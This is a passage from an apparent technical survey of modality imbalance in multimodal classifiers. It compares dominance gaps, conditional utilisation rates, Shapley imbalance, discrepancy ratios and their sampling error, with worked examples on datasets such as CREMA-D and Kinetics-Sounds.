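The first bracket is the accuracy gap between the two separately trained models, which doesn't depend on joint training. The second is how much joint training added to that gap.

*MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) reports all five accuracies for several datasets, so the split is easy to compute. MILES is a balancing method, but the figures below come from the paper's ordinary joint models. LUMA pairs pictures with recordings of people saying the name of the pictured class. MM-IMDb pairs film plots with posters, and its scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The first number in each pair is for the stronger modality, and all figures are in points.

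| | CREMA-D (sound, images) | LUMA (sound, images) | MM-IMDb (text, images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 61.9, 60.7 | 97.2, 79.1 | 64.4, 38.9 |
| Branches | 58.2, 26.6 | 71.0, 29.8 | 62.5, 27.9 |
| Shortfalls | 3.7, 34.1 | 26.2, 49.3 | 1.9, 11.0 |
| Dominance gap | 31.6 | 41.2 | 34.6 |
| Part already in the references | 1.2 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
| Part added by joint training | 30.4 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
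| Joint model | 62.6 | 98.2 | 63.3 |
| Fusion gain | 0.7 | 1.0 | −1.1 |

The gaps on CREMA-D and MM-IMDb are similar in size but have different causes. Joint training accounts for 96% of the gap on CREMA-D and 26% on MM-IMDb, where posters contain less information about a film's genre than plot summaries do. Closing the whole gap on MM-IMDb would require making the text branch worse or finding information in the posters that the image-only model had missed.

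The fusion gain is easy to confuse with the joint model's lead over its own best branch. On CREMA-D that lead is 4.4 points, but the fusion gain is 0.7, because the joint model's audio branch is less accurate than the audio-only model. A positive fusion gain also does not prove that both branches contribute. Khan and colleagues make this point about earlier heart-sound classifiers, including one whose fused score was higher than that of either branch trained alone. A larger network can score slightly higher for reasons unrelated to the second input, such as a training schedule that happens to suit it.

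### Undertrained encoder or uninformative input

Researchers often publish a gap without any references. In *AV-JEPA*, Robson, Mentu and colleagues (2026) trained a single network on sound and video and tested it on AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound. The network's mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks clips for each class and averages over classes, was 32.7 with both inputs, 26.0 with sound only and 12.8 with video only. The researchers describe this as clear audio dominance and connect it to the importance of sound in many AudioSet classes.

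That explanation is plausible, since the labels name sounds. But the same numbers would appear if the network had learned to process video badly, and without a video-only model there is no way to tell which explanation is right. For future work, the paper lists comparing the network with single-modality models and pretraining its visual part on video alone, both of which would help.

On Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of human actions that have a characteristic sound, *AIM* (2025) compares each branch of the joint model with a model trained on that modality alone. The audio branch performs about as well as the audio-only model, while the visual branch is far below the visual-only model. Joint training therefore undertrained the visual encoder and left the audio encoder more or less intact. Vo and colleagues draw a similar distinction among the datasets rated highly imbalanced by their probes.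 They attribute the gap on CREMA-D to audio dominance, but for the sentiment datasets CMU-MOSI and CH-SIMS they note that text-only models come within about one point of the full model. Text is nearly sufficient on those two datasets, so the gap is not good evidence that the model is failing to use the sound and video.

A reference can also look better than it is. On CMU-MOSEI, another sentiment dataset, the audio-only and video-only models of Xu and colleagues scored 71.09% and 71.03%. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) report in *SHAPE* that always answering "positive" gives 71.04%. The two models' F1 scores, about 41.7%, are also almost exactly what always answering "positive" produces, so both models had apparently learned only which class is more common. A sensible baseline is therefore the share of the largest class, which equals one divided by the number of classes only if the classes are equally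 common.

A large shortfall can also make the joint model look more damaged than it is. On LUMA both branches are far below their references, yet the joint model reaches 98.2%. When Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout added the features of the two encoders instead of concatenating them, the audio branch scored 86.7% instead of 71.0%, but the joint model's accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. Each encoder may have learned what the other lacked, in which case each branch would look weak when measured alone even though the joint model has most of what it needs.

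### Judging an encoder by how its features cluster

A reference requires an extra training run for each modality. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing and Re-learning for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, try to judge an encoder during joint training from its features alone. They observe that many balancing methods treat the less accurate modality as undertrained and train it harder, even if it is mostly noise.

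Every few epochs (20 for CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds), the method runs the training clips through one encoder and groups the resulting features with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres and then moves the centres. The number of clusters equals the number of classes. The method then computes the purity of the clusters, which is the share of clips that belong to the most common class in their own cluster. Purity is 1 if every cluster contains a single class, and with six classes it is never below 1/6. The method repeats this on validation clips, which the encoder has not trained on, and takes the difference:

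$$g = |P_{\text{train}} - P_{\text{val}}|$$

A large $g$ means that the encoder separates its training clips much better than new ones, so the method treats the encoder as well learnt or overtrained. It then moves the encoder's weights part of the way back to their starting values:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{init}}, \qquad \alpha = \tanh(\lambda g)$$

The constant $\lambda$ is 3 for CREMA-D. An encoder with a training purity of 0.8 and a validation purity of 0.5 would have $g = 0.3$ and $\alpha \approx 0.72$, so the initial values would make up about 72% of the new weights. With $g = 0.05$, $\alpha$ would be about 0.15. On CREMA-D, the audio encoder had a much larger purity gap than the visual encoder.

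The purity gap $g$ identifies encoders that have trained for too long, but without a reference it cannot distinguish an undertrained encoder from one with an uninformative input. An encoder that has barely started learning and one whose input is mostly noise have low purity on both sets of clips, and so a small $g$. The method resets each of them slightly, which is safer than training a noisy modality harder.

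Wei, Li and their co-authors added random noise to the audio of CREMA-D to test what happens when one input is poor. Ordinary joint training then scored 65.86%, five existing balancing methods scored lower, and their own method scored 69.49%. It is unclear how much information the noisy audio still contained, because ordinary joint training lost only 1.6 points compared with clean audio and they do not report the accuracy of an audio-only model trained on the noisy clips.

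### The conditional utilisation rate

Gaps and shortfalls compare branches that work alone. Wu and colleagues instead ask how much a branch benefits from the other modality. The exchange of information between branches in their networks is known as intermediate fusion. In their hand-gesture classifier, which has a colour branch and a depth branch, let $A_c$ be the accuracy of the colour branch when it receives information from the depth branch, and $A_c'$ its accuracy when training-set averages replace that information. The conditional utilisation rate of depth given colour is

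$$u(\text{depth} \mid \text{colour}) = \frac{A_c - A_c'}{A_c}$$

The rate of colour given depth uses the depth branch's accuracies in the same way. The notation can mislead because the rate for depth comes from the colour branch. The gesture network's losses of 63% and 1% are therefore rates of 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour. For example, if the colour branch scored 0.80 with the depth information, it would score about 0.30 without it.

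Their measure of imbalance, $d_{\text{util}}$, is one rate minus the other, which is 0.62 here. They say it lies between −1 and 1, but this is true only if cutting off a modality never raises a branch's accuracy by much. A branch with an accuracy of 0.2 with the other modality and 0.5 without it has a rate of −1.5.

The value of 0.62 comes from a single trained network. Wu and colleagues also trained 60 gesture networks with 20 different learning rates, and the average imbalance was about 0.4. As a control, they trained networks on two identical copies of one input. The imbalances in these networks were spread symmetrically around zero, so any imbalance in a single one of them came from chance. A high $d_{\text{util}}$ in a single network is therefore weak evidence that one modality tends to dominate, and the average over many training runs is better evidence.

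Late fusion has no exchange between branches to cut off. For these networks, Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout redefine the rates with three accuracies, taking branch accuracies from a classification head on each encoder:

$$u_a = \frac{A_{av} - A_v}{A_{av}}, \qquad u_v = \frac{A_{av} - A_a}{A_{av}}$$

The audio rate is the share of the joint model's accuracy lost when only the visual branch makes the prediction. In the running example, $u_a = (0.62 - 0.30)/0.62 = 0.516$ and $u_v = (0.62 - 0.55)/0.62 = 0.113$, a difference of 0.403. For the CREMA-D model in the table above, the audio and visual rates are 0.575 and 0.070.

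The two definitions have the same name but measure different things. Wu and colleagues compare each branch with itself, so each rate has its own denominator. In the MILES version, both rates have the joint accuracy as their denominator, and the numerator compares the joint classifier with a head that has its own weights. A rate is negative when that head is more accurate than the joint model, which happens in early epochs.

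### Shapley imbalance

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group among its members. Suppose that the players join the group one at a time in a random order, and each receives credit for the rise in earnings when they arrive. A player's Shapley value is the average credit over all orders. In multimodal learning the players are the modalities and the earnings are the classifier's accuracy. Write $v(a)$ for the accuracy with sound only, $v(v)$ with images only, $v(av)$ with both and $v(\emptyset)$ with neither. Two modalities can arrive in only two orders, so

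$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(a) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(av) - v(v)\bigr]$$

and $\phi_v$ has the same form with the modalities exchanged. For the running example:

| Order of arrival | Credit to sound | Credit to images |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, then images | 0.55 − 0.167 = 0.383 | 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.070 |
| Images, then sound | 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.320 | 0.30 − 0.167 = 0.133 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.352 | 0.102 |

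The two values add up to 0.453, which is how far the joint model is above chance. Xu and colleagues define the imbalance of a classifier with two modalities as $|\phi_a - \phi_v|$, here 0.25. They measure each single-input accuracy by masking the other input.

This is the same number as the dominance gap, and it always will be. Subtracting the two formulas gives

$$\phi_a - \phi_v = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[2v(a) - v(\emptyset) - v(av)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(av) + v(\emptyset) - 2v(v)\bigr] = v(a) - v(v)$$

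The joint accuracy and the accuracy without inputs cancel out. The difference between the MILES rates also reduces to the gap, this time divided by the joint accuracy:

$$u_a - u_v = \frac{(A_{av} - A_v) - (A_{av} - A_a)}{A_{av}} = \frac{A_a - A_v}{A_{av}}$$

In the example, 0.25/0.62 = 0.403. Hu and colleagues divide each Shapley value by the joint accuracy, which gives 0.567 and 0.164, and the difference is again 0.403. A dominance gap, a Shapley imbalance and a difference in MILES rates are therefore a single measurement when they are calculated for the same audio-visual model from the same branch accuracies. They can differ in direction only if the branch accuracies were obtained differently.

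The absolute value in Xu and colleagues' definition also removes the sign, so an imbalance of 0.25 does not show which modality leads.

With three modalities the Shapley imbalance does contain more than a gap between branches. The difference between the first two values becomes

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(1) - v(2)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(13) - v(23)\bigr]$$

so it also depends on how well each does when combined with the third. Xu and colleagues take the average size of the three pairwise differences. This matters for datasets with text, sound and video, but not for those with sound and images only.

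The individual Shapley values, unlike their difference, depend on the accuracy with no input. A network whose inputs are both zero gives every clip the same answer, and which class it picks can depend on the random starting weights. Hu and colleagues therefore use the share of the most common class as the no-input accuracy. On CMU-MOSEI this is 71%, which leaves little accuracy above the baseline to divide between the modalities. One of their models scored 80.2%, almost entirely from text, but the text's score was only 11.5% of that accuracy.

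The result depends much more on what $v(a)$ and $v(v)$ stand for. Xu and colleagues mask inputs to one trained network, so their values describe what that network does. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (Chandy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate predictor for each subset of the modalities, so its values describe how useful the inputs can be to a model trained on them. With the CREMA-D figures from MILES, the same formula gives a Shapley imbalance of 31.6 points from the branches, which describes the joint network, and 1.2 points from the references, which describes the data.

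The contribution score also depends on how an input is removed. Hu and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets with images, then replaced each tweet's text with text from another tweet. The classifier lost 65% of its accuracy when the replacement was random, none when it came from a tweet with the same sentiment label, and 97% when it came from a tweet with a different label. The classifier relied completely on the text, but any of these three numbers could be reported as the text's contribution.

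### What to divide the gap by

An accuracy gap of 0.20 seems less serious between 0.90 and 0.70 than between 0.30 and 0.10. For this reason, *AVI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that take in sound and images, uses a relative measure of imbalance. In its example, audio scores 0.30 and vision scores 0.10, so the difference is about 66% of the audio score and 200% of the visual score. Because the benchmark treats hearing and vision as cooperating rather than competing, it divides the difference by the sum of the two scores, which gives 0.50.

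In the running example, dividing the accuracy gap of 0.25 by the sum of the branch accuracies gives 0.29. Dividing it by the joint accuracy gives 0.40, by the stronger branch's accuracy 0.45, and by the weaker branch's accuracy 0.83. All four divisors are valid, but values computed with different divisors are not comparable.

Each MILES rate is a branch's accuracy divided by the joint accuracy, so the difference between the rates shrinks when the joint accuracy rises, even if neither branch changes. For example, if a new training method raises the joint accuracy from 0.62 to 0.75 and leaves the branches at 0.55 and 0.30, the difference falls from 0.40 to 0.33. A relative measure is therefore a poor choice for testing whether better balance leads to higher accuracy, because higher joint accuracy can by itself improve the measure.

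The same arithmetic affects training with MILES. If the absolute difference between the rates exceeds a tolerance after an epoch, the method usually lowers the learning rate of the modality with the higher rate for the next epoch. The best tolerance on LUMA was 0.2, which allows a gap of nearly 20 points between branches when the joint accuracy is 0.98. Early in training, when the joint accuracy is perhaps 0.30, it allows only 6 points, so the allowed gap is smallest when the classifier has learned least. The difference can also exceed 1, contrary to what Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout state, if the gap between branches is larger than the joint accuracy.

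### Inputs that matter only in combination

Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and each clip has a high or low tone and a red or green light, which vary independently. The label is 1 if the tone is high and the light is green, or the tone is low and the light is red, and 0 otherwise. This rule is an exclusive-or. Someone who knows only the tone or only the light has to guess, but someone who knows both can always answer correctly.

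A network that has solved this task has a joint accuracy of 1, and each branch alone is at 0.5, which is chance. The dominance gap is 0, both unimodal references are also at chance, and both shortfalls are 0. From the branch accuracies alone, both inputs seem useless, although removing either one would destroy the classifier. The Shapley value of each is

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.25$$

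and the fusion gain is 0.5. So the Shapley values do register that both inputs matter, but the Shapley *imbalance* is 0, because subtracting one from the other cancels what they have in common.

The Shapley values still leave something out. Suppose that sound and images each reveal the label completely, so either is enough. Each branch then scores 1, and each modality again has a Shapley value of 0.25. Hu and colleagues propose a cooperation score that separates the two cases:

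$$C = v(av) - v(a) - v(v) + v(\emptyset)$$

| | Exclusive-or | Either input is enough | Neither input helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch accuracies | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Joint accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dominance gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| MILES rate of each input | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation score | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the running example the cooperation score is 0.62 − 0.55 − 0.30 + 0.167 = −0.063, which suggests that the two branches mostly get the same clips right.

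Information theory explains why the gap is 0 in all three columns. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) splits the information that two inputs provide about a label into redundancy $R$, which either input provides, the unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$ of each input, and synergy $S$, which appears only when both are present. The first input alone provides $R + U_1$ and the second provides $R + U_2$, so the difference is $U_1 - U_2$. When the other input is already known, the first adds $U_1 + S$ and the second adds $U_2 + S$, so the difference is again $U_1 - U_2$. Comparing the two modalities therefore leaves out redundancy and synergy, and in the exclusive-or all the information is synergy. Accuracy is not information, so this is only an analogy, but it matches the algebra above.

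Real tasks are rarely this extreme, but in some, one modality is nearly useless alone. Hu and colleagues treated the two sentences of SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, as two modalities. A model with only the first sentence scored 33.8%, about chance for three classes. A model with only the second scored 66.3%, and a model that combined both from its first layer scored 82.5%, so adding the first sentence raised accuracy by about 16 points. *BioSync* (2026) constructs the extreme case with a simulated task in which the class is the sign of the product of a hidden quantity in the heartbeat signal and one in the brain signal.

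The late-fusion classifier that most audio-visual studies use cannot solve an exclusive-or. Its score for class 1 relative to class 0 is a sum of an audio term and a visual term, $g(\text{tone}) + h(\text{light}) + c$. The scores for high and green and for low and red must therefore have the same sum as the scores for high and red and for low and green, but the labels require the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative. The network minimizes its cross-entropy loss by giving every clip a probability of 50%, which results in an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0 and Shapley values of 0, the same as if the inputs contained no information. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the late-fusion model on SNLI reached only 69.8%, about 13 points below the model that combined the sentences from the start. A low fusion gain in a late-fusion model may therefore mean that its design cannot represent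 interactions between the inputs, rather than that one input has dominated training.

### Sampling error

An accuracy on a finite test set is an estimate. If the classifier has an accuracy $A$ on $n$ independent clips, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

The two branches of a joint model usually classify the same clips, so the error of the gap depends on how often they succeed and fail together. Clips that both branches get right, or both get wrong, do not contribute to the gap. If $d$ is the share of clips that exactly one branch gets right, then

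$$\mathrm{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\frac{d - G^2}{n}}$$

In *AVNet*, John and Dabaja (2026) tested a network that uses sound and video to sort clips into ambulances, fire engines, police cars and ordinary road scenes. On 281 test clips, the audio branch got 158 right (56.2%) and the video branch 145 (51.6%), while the joint model scored 66.6%. The gap between the branches is 4.6 points, or 13 clips, and each branch's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points.

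John and Dabaja do not report how many clips exactly one branch classified correctly. If the branches' successes were independent, $d$ would be about 0.50 and the standard error of the gap 4.2 points, nearly as large as the gap. The gap would exceed two standard errors only if exactly one branch was right on fewer than about 43 of the 281 clips. Such a low count is unlikely for two encoders that receive different inputs and are each wrong on almost half the clips. Their results therefore do not establish that audio is the stronger modality.

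The joint model's 10.4-point lead over the audio branch is better supported. It is about 2.5 standard errors if the two accuracies are independent, and more if the joint model and the branch tend to be right on the same clips. But John and Dabaja evaluated the joint model on the test set after every epoch and kept the epoch with the best score, which inflates the joint accuracy more than the branch accuracies. The audio branch is also part of the same network, so the lead does not measure the gain from fusion.

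Results for single classes are even noisier. On fire engines, the audio branch was right on 46 of 70 clips and the joint model on 40. John and Dabaja suggest that the look of a large red truck sometimes conflicts with the siren. But the difference may be due to chance, because six clips is more than two standard errors only if there are fewer than ten clips where one model is right and the other is wrong.

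Larger test sets help, but not enough to measure small gaps reliably. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout tested on 1,116 clips from CREMA-D, where an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 1.5 points. They report that their method turned the weaker modality into the stronger one, with 59.9% for audio and 60.8% for images, a difference of about ten clips. The 0.7-point fusion gain of their ordinary joint model is about eight clips. The real errors are probably larger than the standard-error formula gives, because all of CREMA-D was recorded by 91 actors and clips of the same actor are not independent.

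The Shapley imbalance also ignores the sign of the gap, so its random errors do not average out over many test sets as those in a signed gap do. If the two branches of a classifier were equally accurate and the gap had a standard error of 4.2 points, the Shapley imbalance would average about 3.4 points. Estimates of small imbalances from small test sets are therefore biased upwards.

The gap also changes with the random seed used for training, and no formula based on the test clips accounts for this. Over five seeds, Vo and colleagues measured a gap of 26.8 points during training on CREMA-D, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The gap was 17.8 points on CH-SIMS, with a standard deviation of 8.6, and 15.0 points on Twitter15, a dataset of posts with images, with a standard deviation of 9.6. A different set of seeds could move either CH-SIMS or Twitter15 across the 15-point limit between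 high and low imbalance, and Vo and colleagues mark both as provisional.

Chandy and colleagues estimate a range in which the Shapley value for a new example should fall with a chosen probability. They train a predictor for every subset of modalities on half of the data, then estimate the range from the Shapley values of each example in the other half. These values measure reductions in loss instead of gains in accuracy. The range applies to a single input, not the average over a test set, so it does not give an error bar for a published imbalance score. To calculate that error bar, a researcher needs the number of clips that only one branch classifies correctly and the results of several training runs.

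## Ratios of audio to visual confidence during training

Dominance gaps and Shapley values are usually computed from test-set accuracies after training has finished, but a balancing method needs to measure which modality is ahead during training, preferably at every step. The usual solution is to compare the two branches' confidence on the clips in the current batch. The best-known measure of this kind is the discrepancy ratio, which Peng and colleagues introduced as part of the balancing method OGM-GE (on-the-fly gradient modulation with generalization enhancement).

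### From class scores to a discrepancy ratio

The ratio starts from the logit split, with half of the offset $b$ in each part. For each clip $i$ in the batch, with correct class $y_i$, Peng and colleagues apply a softmax to each part separately and keep only the probability of the correct class:

$$q_i^a = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_a\varphi_a(x_i) + \tfrac{b}{2}\right)_{y_i}, \qquad q_i^v = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_v\varphi_v(x_i) + \tfrac{b}{2}\right)_{y_i}$$

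These two numbers are the branches' confidences. The discrepancy ratio adds them up over the batch $B$ and divides one sum by the other:

$$\rho_a = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} q_i^a}{\sum_{i \in B} q_i^v}, \qquad \rho_v = \frac{1}{\rho_a}$$

For example, take a clip that shows one of six emotions. If the audio part is 3.0 for the correct emotion and 0 for the other five, the audio confidence is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+5)$, or 0.80. If the visual part is 0.76 for the correct emotion and 0 for the others, the visual confidence is 0.30. With three more clips, the batch might look like this:

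| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio confidence | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Visual confidence | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The ratio is 3.0/1.2 = 2.5 for audio and 0.4 for visual.

Summing the confidences across clips before dividing limits how much a single clip can change the ratio. If the visual confidence on clip 2 were 0.001 instead of 0.2, that clip's ratio would be 600 and the average of the four clips' ratios would be about 152, while the ratio of the sums would only rise from 2.5 to 3.0.

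The ratio needs no extra network and no test clips. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, the journal version of the work, that OGM lengthens training by about 1%. Vo and colleagues measured an increase of about 6% in their own implementation. When the final classifier has several layers and its logits don't split by modality, Wei and colleagues set one modality's features to zero and use the classifier's output as the other modality's prediction.

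### Slowing the stronger encoder

OGM-GE uses the ratio to shrink the gradient of whichever encoder is ahead. For modality $u$, either audio or visual, the method multiplies the encoder's gradient by

$$k_u = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(\alpha\,\rho_u) & \text{if } \rho_u > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so a larger ratio means a smaller gradient. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this reduction, and Peng and colleagues choose it between 0 and 1 on a validation set. In the example batch with $\alpha = 0.1$, the audio factor is $1 - \tanh(0.25)$, or about 0.76, so the audio encoder takes a step about a quarter smaller than usual, and the visual encoder takes its normal step. Each batch has its own ratio and factor.

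This formula has a jump. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an audio ratio of exactly 1 leaves the audio gradient unchanged, but a ratio of 1.01 cuts it nearly in half. Wei and colleagues changed the factor to $1 - \alpha\tanh(\rho_u - 1)$, which starts at 1, falls smoothly, and never drops below $1 - \alpha$.

| Ratio | 2022 factor, α = 0.1 | 2022 factor, α = 0.5 | 2024 factor, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.995 |
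| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The journal version also uses the ratio in a second method, OPM (on-the-fly prediction modulation), which sometimes drops the stronger modality's features before they reach the classifier. The probability of dropping them grows with the previous batch's ratio. With Wei and colleagues' settings for Kinetics-Sounds, OPM drops the audio features with a probability of about 0.73 when the ratio is 2.5.

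The "GE" in OGM-GE is a separate step that adds random noise to the gradients. Gradients computed from small batches are noisy, and there is evidence that this noise helps a network generalise. Shrinking a gradient also shrinks its noise, so Peng and colleagues add noise back with the same covariance as the batch gradient. On CREMA-D, slowing the stronger encoder without the added noise raised accuracy from 51.7% to 59.0%, and doing both raised it to 61.9%. Adding the noise alone, without using the ratio, raised accuracy from 51.8% to 60.2%. Because the noise alone gives most of the gain, OGM-GE's accuracy is weak evidence that the ratio measures dominance correctly.

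### How the ratio moves during training

Peng and colleagues tracked the audio ratio on VGGSound with and without OGM-GE. The ratio was clearly lower with OGM-GE, which they call "concrete evidence" that the method works. Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on Kinetics-Sounds and saw an obvious drop with both OGM and OPM. The ratio did not reach 1 on either dataset. Both papers attribute this to the data, in which one modality carries more information about the label, so 1 may not be the right target.

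The method slows the encoder in the numerator, so the ratio should fall if the method has any effect. The ratio can fall for two reasons. In the example batch, it would drop from 2.5 to 2.0 if the visual sum rose from 1.2 to 1.5, or if the audio sum fell from 3.0 to 2.4 and the visual branch learned nothing. Wei and colleagues found that their methods ended training on CREMA-D with a higher loss than ordinary joint training, perhaps because the model memorised fewer of its training clips. Lower audio confidence on memorised clips would reduce the ratio by itself.

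New classifiers trained on the frozen VGGSound encoders give better evidence. Both encoders were more accurate after OGM-GE than after ordinary joint training, and the visual encoder improved more, so the visual branch did learn something on this dataset. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders still did not surpass the best models trained on one modality alone.

Wei and colleagues also tried the reverse, enlarging the weaker encoder's gradient and leaving the stronger one's unchanged. On Kinetics-Sounds the ratio stayed very large, and accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 63.9%, compared with 65.4% when they slowed the stronger encoder. On CREMA-D accuracy rose from 66.9% to 67.2%, compared with 74.6% when they slowed the stronger encoder.

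The network's design also affects the ratio. CentralNet, which combines the branches' features at intermediate layers, had a lower ratio on Kinetics-Sounds than plain late fusion, even without a balancing method.

### Averaging over many batches

A single batch may happen to contain clips that are easy to hear or hard to see. Jiang, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Rebalanced Multimodal Learning with Data-aware Unimodal Sampling*, therefore average the confidences over training. If $s_t$ is one modality's mean confidence on the batch at step $t$, their cumulative score is

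$$\hat s_t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\hat s_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,s_t$$

The cumulative score is the plain average of all the batch means so far. For example, batch means of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give cumulative scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each modality has its own classifier and loss in this set-up, so the confidences do not depend on an arbitrary logit split. The comparison between modalities uses the gap between their scores, not a ratio.

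They then use the scores to decide how many clips each encoder receives. A small policy network, trained by reinforcement learning, divides a fixed number of training examples per step between the modalities. In a preliminary experiment on Kinetics-Sounds, halving the audio batch from 64 to 32 clips narrowed the gap in confidence and raised accuracy.

The plain average responds slowly because it gives the first batch as much weight as the latest one. After 1,000 updates, a new batch moves the score by only about a thousandth of the difference between the batch's value and the current score. If a branch's confidence rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over training, its cumulative score at the end is only 0.5. If audio leads by 0.4 during the first half of training and not at all during the second half, the cumulative gap still shows a lead of 0.2 at the end. The running average that Vo and colleagues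 use for their probes responds much faster, because the weight of an old reading halves about every seven readings.

Jiang and colleagues measured a small benefit from cumulative scores. On Kinetics-Sounds, their method reached 74.87% with cumulative scores and 74.53% with single-batch scores. The standard deviation across three runs of the full method was 0.82 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

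### Comparing the size of weight updates

Wu and colleagues monitor training with a different quantity, the conditional learning speed, which compares how much training changes different parts of the network. They propose it as a stand-in for their conditional utilisation rate, which depends on test accuracies and is therefore too slow to compute at every step.

Consider their hand-gesture classifier, in which the colour branch makes a prediction with some help from the depth branch. Let $\theta_c$ be the colour branch's own weights and $\theta_c'$ the weights of the exchange modules that feed into its prediction. For any group of weights, they measure the size of the update at step $i$ by the squared length of the gradient $G_i$ divided by the squared length of the weights:

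$$\mu_i(\theta) = \frac{\lVert G_i \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_i \rVert^2}$$

They divide by the length of the weights because many networks normalise the output of each layer. Doubling all the weights of such a layer changes nothing in its output, so only the direction of the weights matters, and a gradient of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. The conditional learning speed of depth given colour, after $t$ steps, is

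$$s(\text{depth} \mid \text{colour}) = \log \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mu_i(\theta_c')}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mu_i(\theta_c)}$$

The speed of colour given depth uses the depth branch in the same way, and the imbalance $d_{\text{speed}}$ is the speed of depth given colour minus the speed of colour given depth. Suppose the updates to the exchange weights add up to 0.02 for the colour branch and 0.01 for the depth branch, while the updates to the branches' own weights add up to 0.01 and 0.02 respectively. The speeds are then $\log 2 = 0.69$ and $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so $d_{\text{speed}}$ is 1.39. A positive value means that the network is learning to use depth faster than colour.

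Across the sets of networks that Wu and colleagues trained, the distribution of $d_{\text{speed}}$ largely matched the distribution of the imbalance in utilisation rates. The distribution of $d_{\text{speed}}$ was also symmetric around zero when the two inputs were identical copies. Both measures grew under stronger regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. These results support using $d_{\text{speed}}$ as a proxy for the imbalance in groups of networks, but similar distributions do not show that an individual network with a high $d_{\text{speed}}$ also has a high imbalance.

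Using Wu and colleagues' measure for sound and images has two other problems. The exchange modules receive a summary of both branches, so an update to $\theta_c'$ can come from colour as well as depth. A late-fusion network has no exchange modules, so the numerator can't be computed. Wu and colleagues tested the measure on gestures, pictures of 3D objects from two sides and coloured digits, but not on any dataset with sound.

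Their balancing method tracks $d_{\text{speed}}$ and, when it exceeds a limit, takes five training steps that favour the slower modality. As a control, they also chose the favoured modality at random, without measuring anything. On gestures, the average imbalance in utilisation was about 0.4 with ordinary training, 0.3 with the measured version and 0.1 with the random one. For networks trained from scratch, the accuracies were 79.8%, 80.2% and 79.9% respectively, which are too close to tell apart. Measurement helped on the digits, where colour predicts the label in the training data but hardly at all in the validation data. Accuracy there was 45.3% with ordinary training, 91.0% with the measured version and 74.1% with the random one.

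### Confidence and accuracy

The discrepancy ratio compares confidences, which can differ widely between two equally accurate branches. Suppose there are six classes and, on every clip, the audio branch gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, while the visual branch gives it 0.45 and each of the other five classes 0.11. Both branches are right every time, but the ratio is 2.

The ratio can also be 1 when the branches differ in accuracy. Suppose the audio branch gives the correct class a confidence of 0.50 and each wrong class 0.10 on every clip, so it is always right. The visual branch gives the correct class 0.95 on half of the clips and 0.05 on the other half, where it gives a wrong class a higher confidence. Its average confidence in the correct class is also 0.50, so the ratio is 1, but the branches' accuracies differ by 50 percentage points.

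Confidence also depends on the size of a branch's scores. If a good visual encoder feeds into near-zero weights $W_v$, the visual confidence is close to 1/6 on every clip, apart from the effect of the offset. The discrepancy ratio would then show strong audio dominance, even though a linear probe on the encoder would reach high accuracy.

### A scale without an upper limit

The audio ratio lies between 0 and 1 when the visual branch is more confident, but it can be any number above 1 when the audio branch is. This makes averages misleading. If audio is four times as confident in one batch and a quarter as confident in the next, the average ratio is 2.1, although neither modality leads overall. Taking the logarithm first, as Wu and colleagues do, gives 1.39 and −1.39, which average to zero.

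The size of a ratio also depends on the number of classes, so the same ratio does not mean the same thing on every dataset. A branch that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over $K$ classes has a confidence of $1/K$. If the audio branch has a confidence of 0.75 and the visual branch has learned nothing, the ratio is 4.5 on CREMA-D (6 classes), about 23 on Kinetics-Sounds (31 classes) and about 232 on VGGSound (309 classes). With the same $\alpha = 0.1$ in the 2022 formula, the audio encoder would keep 58% of its gradient on CREMA-D and 2% on Kinetics-Sounds.

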